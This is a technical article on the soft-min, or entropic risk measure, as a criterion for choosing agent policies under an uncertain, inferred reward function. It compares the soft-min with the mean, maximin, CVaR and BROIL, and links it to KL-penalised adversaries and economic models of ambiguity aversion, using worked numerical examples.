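# Soft-min and entropic risk criteria for acting under an uncertain reward function

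## Choosing a policy when the reward function is uncertain

The soft-min, called the entropic risk measure in finance, is a formula for scoring a plan when it is uncertain which of several objectives is the right one. It combines the plan's scores under each candidate objective into one number between their average and the lowest of them. In machine learning, the candidate objectives are usually reward functions that an agent has inferred from human behaviour or instructions, and several simpler methods can be used instead of the soft-min.

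At each moment, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, is in some state and takes an action, then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on both. A reward function r assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in every state, possibly at random. The return is the sum of the rewards along one run, often with later rewards counted for less. Because runs differ by chance, a policy is usually measured by its expected return v(π, r), the average return over many runs when rewards are given by r. When r is known, the problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return. But people rarely know how to write r down, and the evidence about it rarely identifies a single r.

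### Why many reward functions survive the evidence

The most direct evidence about the true reward function is one that a designer has written by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who trains a robot among lawns and dirt paths, with a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. After deployment the robot meets lava. The engineer never thought of lava, so the written reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximises that reward may drive straight in. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, where there was no lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as a proxy that provides evidence about the true one. In their model, a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour scores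 on the true reward in the training environment. That environment gives no grounds for preferring the reward that ignores lava to the one that penalises it, so both remain possible.

Demonstrations also leave the reward function uncertain. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's actions. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of the remaining uncertainty. One is that the demonstrations are few. The other is that several reward functions often fit equally well even in the limit of infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

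A third kind of evidence is a person's choice between two clips of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that such preferences can fail to determine even the best policy. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences do not change. But in a task that ends on success or failure, a bonus per step makes it worthwhile to delay, while a penalty per step makes it worthwhile to finish.

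The choice of risk criterion matters only when the surviving candidate reward functions disagree about what to do, which they tend to do in situations the evidence did not cover. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an agent that only needs an optimal policy can use any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

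### The posterior as a list of samples

One response is to treat all the surviving candidates as equally plausible. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the set of these candidates the feasible set. The Bayesian response is to assign probabilities, starting from a prior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions before any evidence. Multiplying each reward function's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that reward function were true, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives the posterior.

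For demonstrations, the second factor usually comes from the Boltzmann model, in which the expert in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and c measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. If c is zero, the expert acts at random and the demonstrations carry no information about the reward. A single mistake by the expert counts as strong evidence about the reward when c is very large.

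Except in a few special cases, nobody can write this posterior as a formula. Computing the rescaling constant alone requires a sum or integral over an enormous space, and in inverse reward design each term involves solving a planning problem. Researchers therefore mostly use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This produces a finite list of reward functions r_1, …, r_N. In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) use 2,000 of them, each with probability 1/2,000. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) run a chain of 20,000 steps and thin it to 20 reward functions. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues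 (2025) take 200 to 1,000 steps, depending on the environment, and keep every other one. The newer method of Bajgar and colleagues fits a Gaussian distribution instead, which takes much less computation and works even on Atari games from raw pixels. A planner can still draw samples from that distribution and use them in the same way.

Each of the N reward hypotheses r_i has probability p_i, and a fixed policy π has expected return v_i = v(π, r_i) under r_i. The agent has to compare policies using each policy's N expected returns and their probabilities.

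The spread among the v_i reflects only epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which reward function is true. It leaves out aleatoric uncertainty, which is chance in how events unfold once the reward function is fixed, because each v_i already averages over it. In the gridworlds (small maps of square cells) that Bajgar and colleagues use, uncertainty about whether a given cell is good or bad is epistemic. The agent also makes a random move one time in ten, whatever it intended, and this randomness is aleatoric. More demonstrations can reduce the uncertainty about the cells but not the randomness of the moves.

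Aleatoric and epistemic risk also differ when the agent repeats a task. Slips average out over a thousand trips, but a mistake about the reward function does not, because a cell that is harmful on the first trip is harmful on all the others. This is a reason to be more cautious about epistemic risk. Earlier risk-averse methods for learning from demonstrations mostly addressed aleatoric risk and took a single reward function as given, and Brown and colleagues see no obvious way to adapt them to epistemic risk.

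### Mean, hard minimum and CVaR

Javed and colleagues study a robot that steers towards a goal past grey regions of uncertain cost. A region might be grass that is easy to cross, or the grass might hide mud and holes. A one-shot version of the task, without the driving, is enough to compare the criteria. The robot either goes round the region, which is worth 0 under every hypothesis, or crosses it, which is worth the following:

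| Reward hypothesis | r_1 | r_2 | r_3 | r_4 | r_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of crossing, v_i | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Probability, p_i | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(The reward formula printed in their paper subtracts these numbers, but the discussion treats positive ones as good, and the table follows the discussion.)

The mean is Σ p_i v_i. For crossing, it is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = +5, so a robot that maximises the mean crosses. Expected return is linear in the reward function, so the mean of the v_i equals the expected return under the averaged reward function Σ p_i r_i. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) plan this way in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. The method works with any ordinary planner, but averaging discards all information about spread. A region worth +5 for certain looks the same as one with a mean of +5 and a one-in-twenty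 chance of −500. Averaging can even make an unknown region look mildly good. In a robot-arm task of Javed and colleagues, the demonstrations contained no information about one region, and its weight in the posterior ranged from −1 to +1. The average happened to be positive, so an agent optimising the mean had a reason to enter.

A policy's hard minimum is its lowest v_i, and a maximin agent picks the policy with the highest minimum. Crossing has a minimum of −500, against 0 for going round, so this agent goes round. The criterion ignores probabilities, which is an advantage for someone who has only a feasible set and no basis for weighting its members. But the agent would still go round if r_1 had a probability of one in a million and every other hypothesis gave crossing an enormous reward. Brown and colleagues criticize a robot that refuses to touch an unfamiliar patch of red flooring because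 it could conceivably be lava. Such a policy is silly for a vacuum cleaner, but something close to it is sensible for a car that sees an unknown object on the road.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst stated fraction of probability. In the example the worst 10% consists of r_1 and r_2, with 0.05 each, and the average is (0.05 × (−500) + 0.05 × (−40)) / 0.1 = −270. Again the robot goes round. Where the boundary falls inside a single hypothesis, CVaR counts only as much of its probability as the fraction needs. For a worst fraction δ, the general formula for a finite list is

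CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/δ) Σ p_i max(0, σ − v_i) ],

in which σ acts as the cutoff below which returns belong to the tail. Putting σ = −40 gives −40 − 10 × 0.05 × 460 = −270, as before. Averaging over the tail matters here. The cutoff alone, which risk managers call value at risk, can be 0 for crossing at the 10% level, level with going round, and it would remain 0 if the −500 became −5,000.

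CVaR has the opposite weakness because it ignores everything above the cutoff. Raising the 50 to 5,000 would leave CVaR at −270, even though the mean would rise to nearly 2,000. The result also depends on the chosen fraction. At 4%, the level in the original experiment, the tail lies wholly inside r_1 and CVaR equals the hard minimum, while at 100% it equals the mean. Crossing beats going round only when the fraction exceeds 90%, which makes the tail almost the whole distribution.

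The choice of criterion matters less often than the example suggests. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the mean with policies that maximise CVaR over the worst 10%, on 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells each. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100. With samples from an accurate posterior, the CVaR policy raised the average over the worst 10% from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the posterior mean from 112.1 to 107.7. (Posterior averages can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the top of the scale.) On the true reward, the two policies scored almost the same, at 75.8 and 75.4. A gain of about two points is smaller than the standard errors on those figures. With their own approximate posterior, the CVaR policy gained only 0.7 points of CVaR and lost almost 17 points of mean. The two criteria favour different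 policies when a small average gain comes with a rare disaster, and randomly scattered rewards seldom produce that combination.

### BROIL, a weighted compromise

The obvious way to avoid both extremes is to mix them. Brown and colleagues propose a method called BROIL, after the title of their paper, which chooses the policy that maximises

λ · mean + (1 − λ) · CVaR,

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the mean, at λ = 0 it is CVaR, and they use the word "soft-robustness" for everything strictly between. In the example with the 10% tail, crossing scores 5λ − 270(1 − λ), which is positive only when λ is above about 0.98. A user who thinks of λ = 0.9 as "mostly the mean" would still get a robot that goes round.

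For problems with finitely many states and known dynamics, BROIL reduces to a linear program. The program represents a policy by its occupancies, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Every v_i is linear in these occupancies, and the formula for CVaR adds only the variable σ and some piecewise linear terms, so a standard solver finds the optimum in polynomial time.

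Brown and colleagues test it on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state, the owner can replace parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing at a cost that is usually low but occasionally very large. They draw 2,000 reward functions and take the worst 1% as the tail. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always does in the fourth. Values in between lower the average return slightly but greatly improve the return in the tail.

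They also apply the criterion to the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis. In a small map with one ambiguous demonstration, the most cautious policy by this relative measure avoids all the doubtful red cells. The most cautious policy by plain return takes a short cut through one of them, because it must also guard against hypotheses under which the longer route has a low return. The choice of quantity can therefore matter as much as the degree of caution.

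BROIL lies between the mean and the tail, but it is not smooth in the policy. Suppose a robot spends a share θ of its time on one job and the rest on another, and two equally likely hypotheses each reward only one of the jobs. Then v_1 = θ and v_2 = 1 − θ. The hard minimum and CVaR at 10% both rise with slope 1 until θ = 1/2, then fall with slope −1. The mean is 1/2 for every θ, so mixing it in makes the corner shallower without removing it. An algorithm that improves a policy by small steps therefore responds to one hypothesis on one side of the corner and switches abruptly to the other hypothesis on the other side. Javed and colleagues suspected this kind of switching when their training became unstable at λ near zero, although the smooth alternative they tried gave similar results.

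That alternative was the entropic risk measure, or soft-min. Brown and colleagues had already noted that their approach extends to it, though this requires solving a convex program, which is still tractable, instead of a linear one. The soft-min gives every hypothesis some weight, shifts the weights gradually as the policy changes, and has a single parameter, whereas BROIL has both λ and the tail fraction.

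## The soft-min formula, from the average to the worst case

For a policy whose expected returns are v_1, …, v_N under reward hypotheses with probabilities p_1, …, p_N, the soft-min is

S = −(1/α) log Σ p_i exp(−α v_i),

where log is the natural logarithm and the risk aversion α is greater than zero. A higher S is better. The formula may look arbitrary, but it follows from a common way of modelling people who dislike gambling.

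### From utility back to reward

Economists describe such people with a utility function, which assigns a worth to each amount of money. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) derives the entropic formula from an exponential utility, and the same derivation works for expected returns.

The first step replaces each v_i by the utility −exp(−α v_i). This utility rises with v_i but flattens out, so losing 100 takes away more utility than gaining 100 adds. The second step averages the utilities, weighting each by p_i. The result is on a scale that nobody can compare with a return, so the third step looks for the certain return S that has the same utility as the average:

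−exp(−αS) = −Σ p_i exp(−α v_i).

Solving for S gives the soft-min. Economists call S the certainty equivalent, because an agent with this utility is indifferent between receiving S for sure and facing the uncertain v_i.

In the example of the robot and the doubtful region, the five utilities of crossing at α = 0.01 are about −148.4, −1.49, −1, −0.67 and −0.61. Their weighted average is −8.14, and r_1 contributes −7.42 of that even though its probability is only one in twenty. A certain return has a utility of −8.14 if it equals −100 × log 8.14, or about −210, so the robot would rather accept a certain loss of 200 than cross.

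Any increasing utility function has a certainty equivalent. The reason to choose the exponential is that adding a constant to every outcome then adds exactly that constant to S. With a square-root utility, equal chances of 0 and 100 are worth 25 for certain, but adding 100 to both outcomes raises that to about 146 rather than 125, because an agent with this utility becomes less averse to a given gamble as it gets richer. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, cite a result of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that, leaving risk-seeking agents aside, the only certainty equivalents that shift by exactly the added constant are the exponential one and the plain average. CVaR also shifts this way, but it is not the certainty equivalent of any strictly increasing utility, since it ignores improvements above its cutoff.

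The utility here applies to v_i, not to the return of a single run. *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2020) uses the formula in the same way, but for uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions instead of uncertainty about rewards. Mortensen and Talebi apply it to randomness in outcomes. If an agent took the exponential of the return on each run and then averaged over both runs and hypotheses, its score could be lower than S but never higher, because the score would penalize chance variation in returns as well as uncertainty about the reward.

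### Bounds and limits

Let m be the lowest of the v_i and p its probability, or the combined probability if several hypotheses tie for worst. Every term exp(−α v_i) is at most exp(−αm), so their weighted average is too. Taking logarithms and dividing by −α reverses the inequality and gives S ≥ m. The weighted average is also at least as large as the contribution of the worst hypothesis alone, which is p·exp(−αm), and this gives

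S ≤ m + (1/α) log(1/p).

Jensen's inequality gives a second upper bound on S. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, and the exponential is convex, so Σ p_i exp(−α v_i) ≥ exp(−α Σ p_i v_i). Therefore S is never above the mean.

As α grows, (1/α) log(1/p) shrinks to zero, so S tends to m, the worst case. When α is small, exp(−α v_i) is 1 − α v_i plus terms of order α². The weighted average is then 1 − α Σ p_i v_i plus terms of the same order, and its logarithm is −α Σ p_i v_i to first order. Dividing by −α and letting α go to zero gives the mean, Σ p_i v_i.

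Between these limits, S decreases as α increases. If α′ is larger than α, the function x^(α′/α) is convex for positive x, so Jensen's inequality, applied to the numbers exp(−α v_i), shows that S at α′ is no higher than S at α. Föllmer and Knispel add that the decrease is strict unless all the v_i are equal.

The bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so making the worst hypothesis ten times less likely raises the bound by only 2.3/α. Suppose r_1 has a probability of one in a million, the case in which the hard minimum looked too cautious, and the probability removed from r_1 goes to r_5. The soft-min of crossing is then +29 with α = 0.01, so the robot crosses, but −362 with α = 0.1, so it still goes round. As a rule of thumb, a bad hypothesis begins to dominate when α times the loss it predicts exceeds log(1/p). With a large α, the soft-min is therefore almost as insensitive to probability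 as the hard minimum.

### The running example

With the original probabilities, log(1/p) is log 20, or about 3.0. The table shows the soft-min of crossing at four levels of risk aversion, along with the temperature 1/α and the upper bound that uses p.

| α | Temperature 1/α | Soft-min of crossing | Bound m + (1/α) log(1/p) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | +4.3 | +29,457 | cross |
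| 0.001 | 1,000 | −3.2 | +2,496 | go round |
| 0.01 | 100 | −210 | −200 | go round |
| 0.1 | 10 | −470 | −470 | go round |

At the two lower values of α, the bound is far above the mean of +5, so it gives no information. At α = 0.1, it matches the soft-min to the nearest whole number because r_1 accounts for almost all of the sum.

The choice flips near α = 0.00065, where Σ p_i exp(−α v_i) passes through 1. That is a temperature of about 1,550, nearly three times the spread between the best and worst values of crossing. At a temperature of 550, equal to that spread, S is −12 and the robot goes round, although someone choosing that temperature might expect mild caution. The soft-min reaches −270, the CVaR over the worst 10%, at α of about 0.013.

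The preference flips only once because going round is worth 0 at every α, while the soft-min of crossing falls as α rises. When both policies are uncertain, their ranking can flip more than once, but only finitely often, because it depends on the sign of a finite sum of exponentials in α. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for sequential planning under chance in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*. The best policy changes only at finitely many breakpoints in the risk parameter, though a policy may be best on several separate intervals. Small errors in choosing α are therefore usually harmless, except close to a breakpoint.

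### The mean, the variance and the skew

When α is small but not zero, a power series shows what the soft-min penalises. Write μ for the mean of the v_i and σ² for their variance, and let κ_3 be the third central moment, the average of (v_i − μ)³. It is negative when the distribution has a long tail of bad outcomes. Since adding a constant to every v_i adds it to S, the mean can be taken out first:

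S = μ − (1/α) log Σ p_i exp(−α(v_i − μ)).

Expanding the exponentials turns the sum into 1 + α²σ²/2 − α³κ_3/6 plus terms of order α⁴. There is no term in α because the deviations from the mean average to zero. To this order the logarithm simply removes the 1, so

S = μ − (α/2)σ² + (α²/6)κ_3 − …

Mathematicians call this a cumulant expansion. The next term is −(α³/24)κ_4, where κ_4 is the average fourth power of the deviations minus 3σ⁴.

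For crossing, μ is 5, σ² is 14,035 and κ_3 is about −6.4 million. At α = 0.001, the mean and variance terms give −2.0, and adding the third term gives −3.1, close to the exact −3.2. At α = 0.01, the series gives −65 with two terms, −172 with three and −283 with four, while the exact value is −210. The series is therefore useful only for mild risk aversion. Here the rare disaster makes the skew matter even at small α, and leaving out the skew term would put the flip at α = 0.00071 instead of 0.00065.

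For a Gaussian distribution the series stops after the variance. To see this, multiply exp(−αv) by the Gaussian density, which is proportional to exp(−(v − μ)²/(2σ²)), and complete the square in the exponent. The product is another Gaussian curve with the same width, its centre moved down by ασ², times the constant exp(−αμ + α²σ²/2). The curve integrates to 1, so only the constant remains, and

S = μ − (α/2)σ²

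holds exactly at every α. This case arises whenever the posterior over rewards is a joint Gaussian, since the expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the reward and therefore Gaussian too. A Gaussian has no lowest value, however, so S goes to minus infinity as α grows instead of settling at a worst case. If the lower tail thins out more slowly than an exponential, S is minus infinity at every positive α. A finite list of samples always has a lowest value, so it hides this problem.

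Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the same expansion for the scores that reward models (learned judges of quality) give to a language model's answers. They point out that a rule already used to combine such scores, subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, is exactly the soft-min when the distribution is Gaussian. In their example, eight of ten reward models rate a suspect answer highly and two rate it poorly. At low temperatures the variance rule gives the answer a score below the lowest of the ten, which no weighted average of them could produce. The same happens in the running example, where at α = 0.1 the mean minus the variance penalty is −697, even though no hypothesis puts crossing below −500.

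### Formal properties

Föllmer and Knispel treat the entropic risk measure as a capital requirement, the amount of money a bank must add to a position to make it acceptable. Their measure equals −S, with α as its parameter, so their results hold here with the signs reversed.

The soft-min is monotonic, meaning that if one policy does at least as well as another under every hypothesis, its soft-min is at least as high. This follows because each exp(−α v_i) falls as v_i rises. The variance rule lacks this property. Suppose α is 0.01 and the value of crossing under r_5 rises from 50 to 500, with nothing else changed. The soft-min rises slightly, from −210 to −207, but the mean minus the variance penalty drops from −65 to −209 because the penalty grows by more than the mean.

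Adding a constant c to every v_i raises S by c, provided c is the same under every hypothesis. This property, translation invariance, singled out the exponential utility.

The soft-min is also concave. If an agent tosses a coin at the start of each run to decide between two policies with returns v_i and w_i, its expected return under r_i is the average of the two. Concavity means that S for this mixture is at least the average of the two policies' own soft-mins. The inequality of Hölder gives the proof, since it bounds the sum of exponentials for the mixture by the corresponding geometric mean of the sums for v and w. In the earlier example of a robot that splits its time between two jobs, with v_1 = θ and v_2 = 1 − θ equally likely, the soft-min works out as

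S = 1/2 − (1/α) log cosh(α(θ − 1/2)).

At α = 10, either job alone scores 0.07 and an even split scores 0.5. The curve is smooth at θ = 1/2, where the hard minimum has a corner. Financial regulators care about concavity because a measure without it, such as value at risk, can penalise a bank for diversifying.

The soft-min lacks positive homogeneity, the property that multiplying every v_i by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant. The mean, the hard minimum and CVaR all have this property. A convex risk measure that has it is called coherent, and Föllmer and Knispel, as well as Russel and colleagues, note that the entropic measure is not coherent. For a positive constant c, the soft-min of the values c·v_i at risk aversion α is c times the soft-min of the v_i at risk aversion cα. Doubling all the values at α = 0.001 therefore takes the score of crossing from −3.2 to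 −28.5 instead of −6.4, so a value of α can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Unlike CVaR, the soft-min is additive when uncertainties are independent. If a policy's return is the sum of two such parts, the average of the exponentials factorises and S is the sum of the two parts' soft-mins. An agent can therefore assess unrelated doubts separately, but combining independent risks never reduces the penalty for each. Föllmer and Knispel (2011), in *Convex Capital Requirements for Large Portfolios*, study an insurer with many independent, identical contracts. As contracts accumulate, the capital needed per contract falls towards the expected loss under CVaR but stays at its single-contract level under the entropic measure.

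Suppose a robot faces 10,000 regions like the one in the example, with independent uncertainty about each. Crossing them all has a mean total of +50,000, and the chance that the total is negative is below one in ten thousand. CVaR over the worst 10% is about +29,000, so a CVaR agent crosses. At α = 0.001 the soft-min is −32,000, so a soft-min agent goes around every region. This is consistent with how it refuses a single crossing, but few designers would want it. A fixed α preserves the agent's attitude to each region as the task grows, but not its attitude to the task as a whole.

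### Formulas that resemble the soft-min

Several related formulas also go by the name soft-min or something close to it. The most common variant leaves out the probabilities:

−(1/α) log Σ exp(−α v_i).

With N equally likely hypotheses, leaving out the probabilities gives S − log(N)/α. This score is never above the hard minimum and can fall below it by as much as log(N)/α, which happens when all the hypotheses agree on the policy's value. With 2,000 samples and α = 0.01, a policy worth 0 under every sample would score −760. As α goes to zero, the score goes to minus infinity instead of the mean. The omission doesn't change the ranking of policies over a fixed list of samples, because it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. But it matters when someone compares the score with a fixed threshold or with a score from a list of a different length. If the hypotheses are not equally likely,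 the omission can also change the ranking.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, define an objective called Soft MaxMin for combining several reward functions. It is the weighted average

Σ v_i exp(−α v_i) / Σ exp(−α v_i).

Putting p_i in front of each exponential in Soft MaxMin makes it the mean of the v_i under the tilted posterior, the reweighted probabilities that favour hypotheses under which the policy does badly. Like the soft-min, this weighted version ranges from the mean to the hard minimum, but it approaches the minimum faster. For small α it subtracts ασ² from the mean, twice the soft-min's penalty. At α = 0.01, crossing scores −454 under the weighted version and −210 under the soft-min. The derivative of αS with respect to α is the weighted version, so the soft-min at α is the average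 of the weighted version over all levels of risk aversion from 0 to α. The soft-min is therefore never lower than the weighted version at the same α.

A more serious difference is that Soft MaxMin is not monotone. Raising the value of crossing under r_5 from 50 to 500 lowers its score from −454 to −469, because the increase sharply reduces r_5's weight and most of the lost weight moves to r_1. An agent that maximises this score can therefore prefer a policy that is worse under one hypothesis and no better under any other. Skalse and Abate offer the formula only as one example of how to smooth a minimum. The log-sum-exp is safer for choosing among policies under reward uncertainty.

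Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization is a way of combining conflicting objectives. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, state it for costs to minimise. For returns, and with 1/α in place of their smoothing parameter, it is

(1/α) log Σ exp(α λ_i (z_i − v_i)),

where lower is better. Here z_i is the best return that any policy can achieve under objective i, or slightly more, and the weights λ_i express how much a user cares about each objective. The sum is not an average, so the result exceeds the largest weighted shortfall by up to log(N)/α, the same gap as in the unaveraged formula.

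The main difference from the soft-min is that the weights multiply the shortfalls inside the exponential. As α grows, the probabilities lose their effect on the soft-min, while the λ_i keep their full effect here. Suppose that the robot uses the p_i as weights and can only cross or go round, so that z is 0, 0, 0, 40 and 50. The largest weighted shortfall for crossing is 0.05 × 500 = 25, under r_1. The largest for going round is 0.4 × 50 = 20, under r_5, because the robot would miss a return of 50. At large α the robot therefore goes round, as it would with the soft-min. If the probability of r_1 were half as large, the weighted shortfall for crossing under r_1 would be 12.5 and the robot would cross at large α, but with the soft-min it would still go round.

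## The worst-case reading of the formula, and whether a single reward function could replace it

One derivation of the soft-min starts from an exponential utility, which represents a dislike of risk. Another starts from distrust of the posterior probabilities and gives the same value. This second derivation shows in what sense the soft-min is a worst case.

### An adversary who reweights the hypotheses

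Suppose an adversary may replace the posterior probabilities p_i with other probabilities q_i before the agent averages the v_i. An adversary with no restrictions would put all the probability on the worst hypothesis, and the average would be the hard minimum. To prevent this, the adversary has to pay for departing from the posterior. The payment depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

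KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i).

Hypotheses with q_i = 0 add nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, by the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 applied to each p_i/q_i. It is infinite if q gives positive probability to a hypothesis whose posterior probability is zero.

The soft-min is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

S = min over q of [ Σ q_i v_i + (1/α) KL(q‖p) ].

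To prove this, write Z for Σ p_i exp(−α v_i), so that S = −(1/α) log Z, and write the tilted posterior as q*_i = p_i exp(−α v_i)/Z. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives v_i = S + (1/α) log(p_i/q*_i). Substituting this into the bracket cancels the p_i and leaves

S + (1/α) KL(q‖q*).

The second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. The minimum is therefore S, and only the tilted posterior reaches it.

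The price per unit of divergence is 1/α, measured in units of reward, so a larger α makes it cheaper for the adversary to distort the probabilities. For the robot that may cross a doubtful region, the adversary's best choices are as follows:

| α | Price 1/α | Tilted probability of r_1 | Average under tilted posterior | Payment | Soft-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8.2% | −12.7 | 9.5 | −3.2 |
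| 0.01 | 100 | 91% | −453.8 | 244.1 | −209.7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% | −500 | 30 | −470 |

At α = 0.01, the adversary could put all the probability on r_1, but the penalty would be 100 × log 20, or about 300, for a total of −200. Putting 91% on r_1 gives a slightly lower total. The total for any fixed q is an upper bound on S, and the two bounds derived earlier come from putting all the probability on the worst hypothesis and from leaving the posterior unchanged.

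CVaR also has an adversary, and Bäuerle and Rieder (2019) describe both its version and the soft-min's in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity*. Under CVaR, the adversary faces no penalty but may not multiply any probability by more than 1/δ, where δ is the fraction in the tail. With δ = 10%, it raises the probabilities of r_1 and r_2 from 0.05 to 0.5 each, which gives the −270 found earlier. The soft-min has no such cap, and at α = 0.01 its adversary multiplies the probability of r_1 by 18.

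Neither adversary can use a reward function that is missing from the sample. If none of the sampled reward functions penalises lava, no value of α will make the agent avoid it. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* makes a similar distinction between concerns about the prior over a family of models and concerns about errors in the models themselves. The soft-min addresses only concerns about the prior.

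### Multiplier preferences and smooth ambiguity

Economists reached the same formula by studying people who do not trust their probabilities. In 2001, Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed that an agent that doubts its best guess p should score a plan by the lowest value, over all distributions q, of the plan's expected utility under q plus θ·KL(q‖p), where θ = 1/α. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, works out which patterns of choice would show that someone scores plans this way.

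The motivating case is a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because indifference between the colours implies a probability of one half, which would make the urns equally attractive.

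The soft-min reproduces the pattern. Suppose a winning bet is worth 100 and α is 0.01. A bet on the known urn is worth 50, because the agent averages over its known chances. For the unknown urn, the agent treats "red" and "black" as equally likely hypotheses, and a bet on either colour is worth 100 under one and 0 under the other. The soft-min of either bet is then 38.

Strzalecki's main result concerns variational preferences, a broader class in which the adversary's penalty can be any convex function of q. Within this class, only multiplier preferences, including the limit of full trust in p, satisfy Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Applied to rewards, the principle requires that if two policies do equally well under some hypotheses, their ranking should not depend on how well they do under those hypotheses. The soft-min satisfies this because the common terms cancel when the agent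 compares two sums of p_i exp(−α v_i). An example shows that the hard minimum violates the principle. Suppose one policy is worth 2 and 3 under the first two hypotheses, another is worth 0 and 10, and both are worth c under a third. A maximin agent prefers the first policy if c is 5 but is indifferent if c is −1.

The result gives a reason for the logarithm in the KL divergence, which might otherwise seem chosen for convenience. It doesn't show that an agent ought to satisfy the axioms, and it doesn't determine the value of α.

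QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, an online economics lecture, lists multiplier preferences separately from risk-sensitive ones because only multiplier preferences express a dislike of not knowing a probability distribution. With the same p and α, the two give the same ranking, so an agent's choices cannot reveal which motive it has. The motive still matters when choosing α, because a designer who dislikes large losses would consider how much average return to give up to avoid one, while a designer who distrusts the posterior would consider how wrong its probabilities could be.

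The second economic model separates belief from attitude. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, consider an agent that has several probability models π and a belief μ about which is right. It scores a plan f by

E_μ φ(E_π u(f)),

where u is the utility of an outcome and φ is an increasing function. The agent first averages over chance within each model, then applies φ, then averages over models. If φ is concave, it dislikes not knowing the model. With φ(x) = −exp(−αx), reward hypotheses in place of models and v_i as the inner average, this is the soft-min before conversion back to units of reward. As ambiguity aversion grows without limit, Klibanoff and colleagues recover the maximin rule, in agreement with the limit of the soft-min at large α.

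Their models differ in the probabilities of events, while reward hypotheses differ in how good the events are. Bäuerle and Rieder cover both cases with an unknown parameter that can affect costs and transition probabilities.

The interpretation of φ as pure attitude is disputed. *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses an Ellsberg-style thought experiment to question the model's axioms, and therefore the claim that it separates ambiguity from the agent's attitude to it. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the model a new axiomatic foundation and showed that choices determine its parameters uniquely. They study a special case in which the agent believes data could eventually reveal the true model. That condition fits reward inference poorly, since several reward functions can explain even unlimited demonstrations equally well.

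### Whether an agent should be averse to ambiguity

The argument for risk aversion is that posterior probabilities depend on assumptions the designer can't check. A different prior, or a different guess at how reliably the expert picks the best action, could change the probability of r_1 from 5% to 10%. A policy chosen for its mean alone may then turn out to be bad. The designer sets the adversary's penalty according to how much they want to guard against such errors. This protection seems most valuable against mistakes about the reward that an agent would repeat on every run.

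Aversion matters less when the agent can learn. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply the soft-min to a posterior over environments, including their rewards. In a gridworld that the agents kept exploring, risk-averse and risk-neutral policies behaved almost identically, apart from a small difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the mildest of three levels of aversion made the agent overly cautious, while the two stronger levels made it behave much like an ordinary learner. The formula predicts the opposite order, so noise in training may have mattered more than the parameter.

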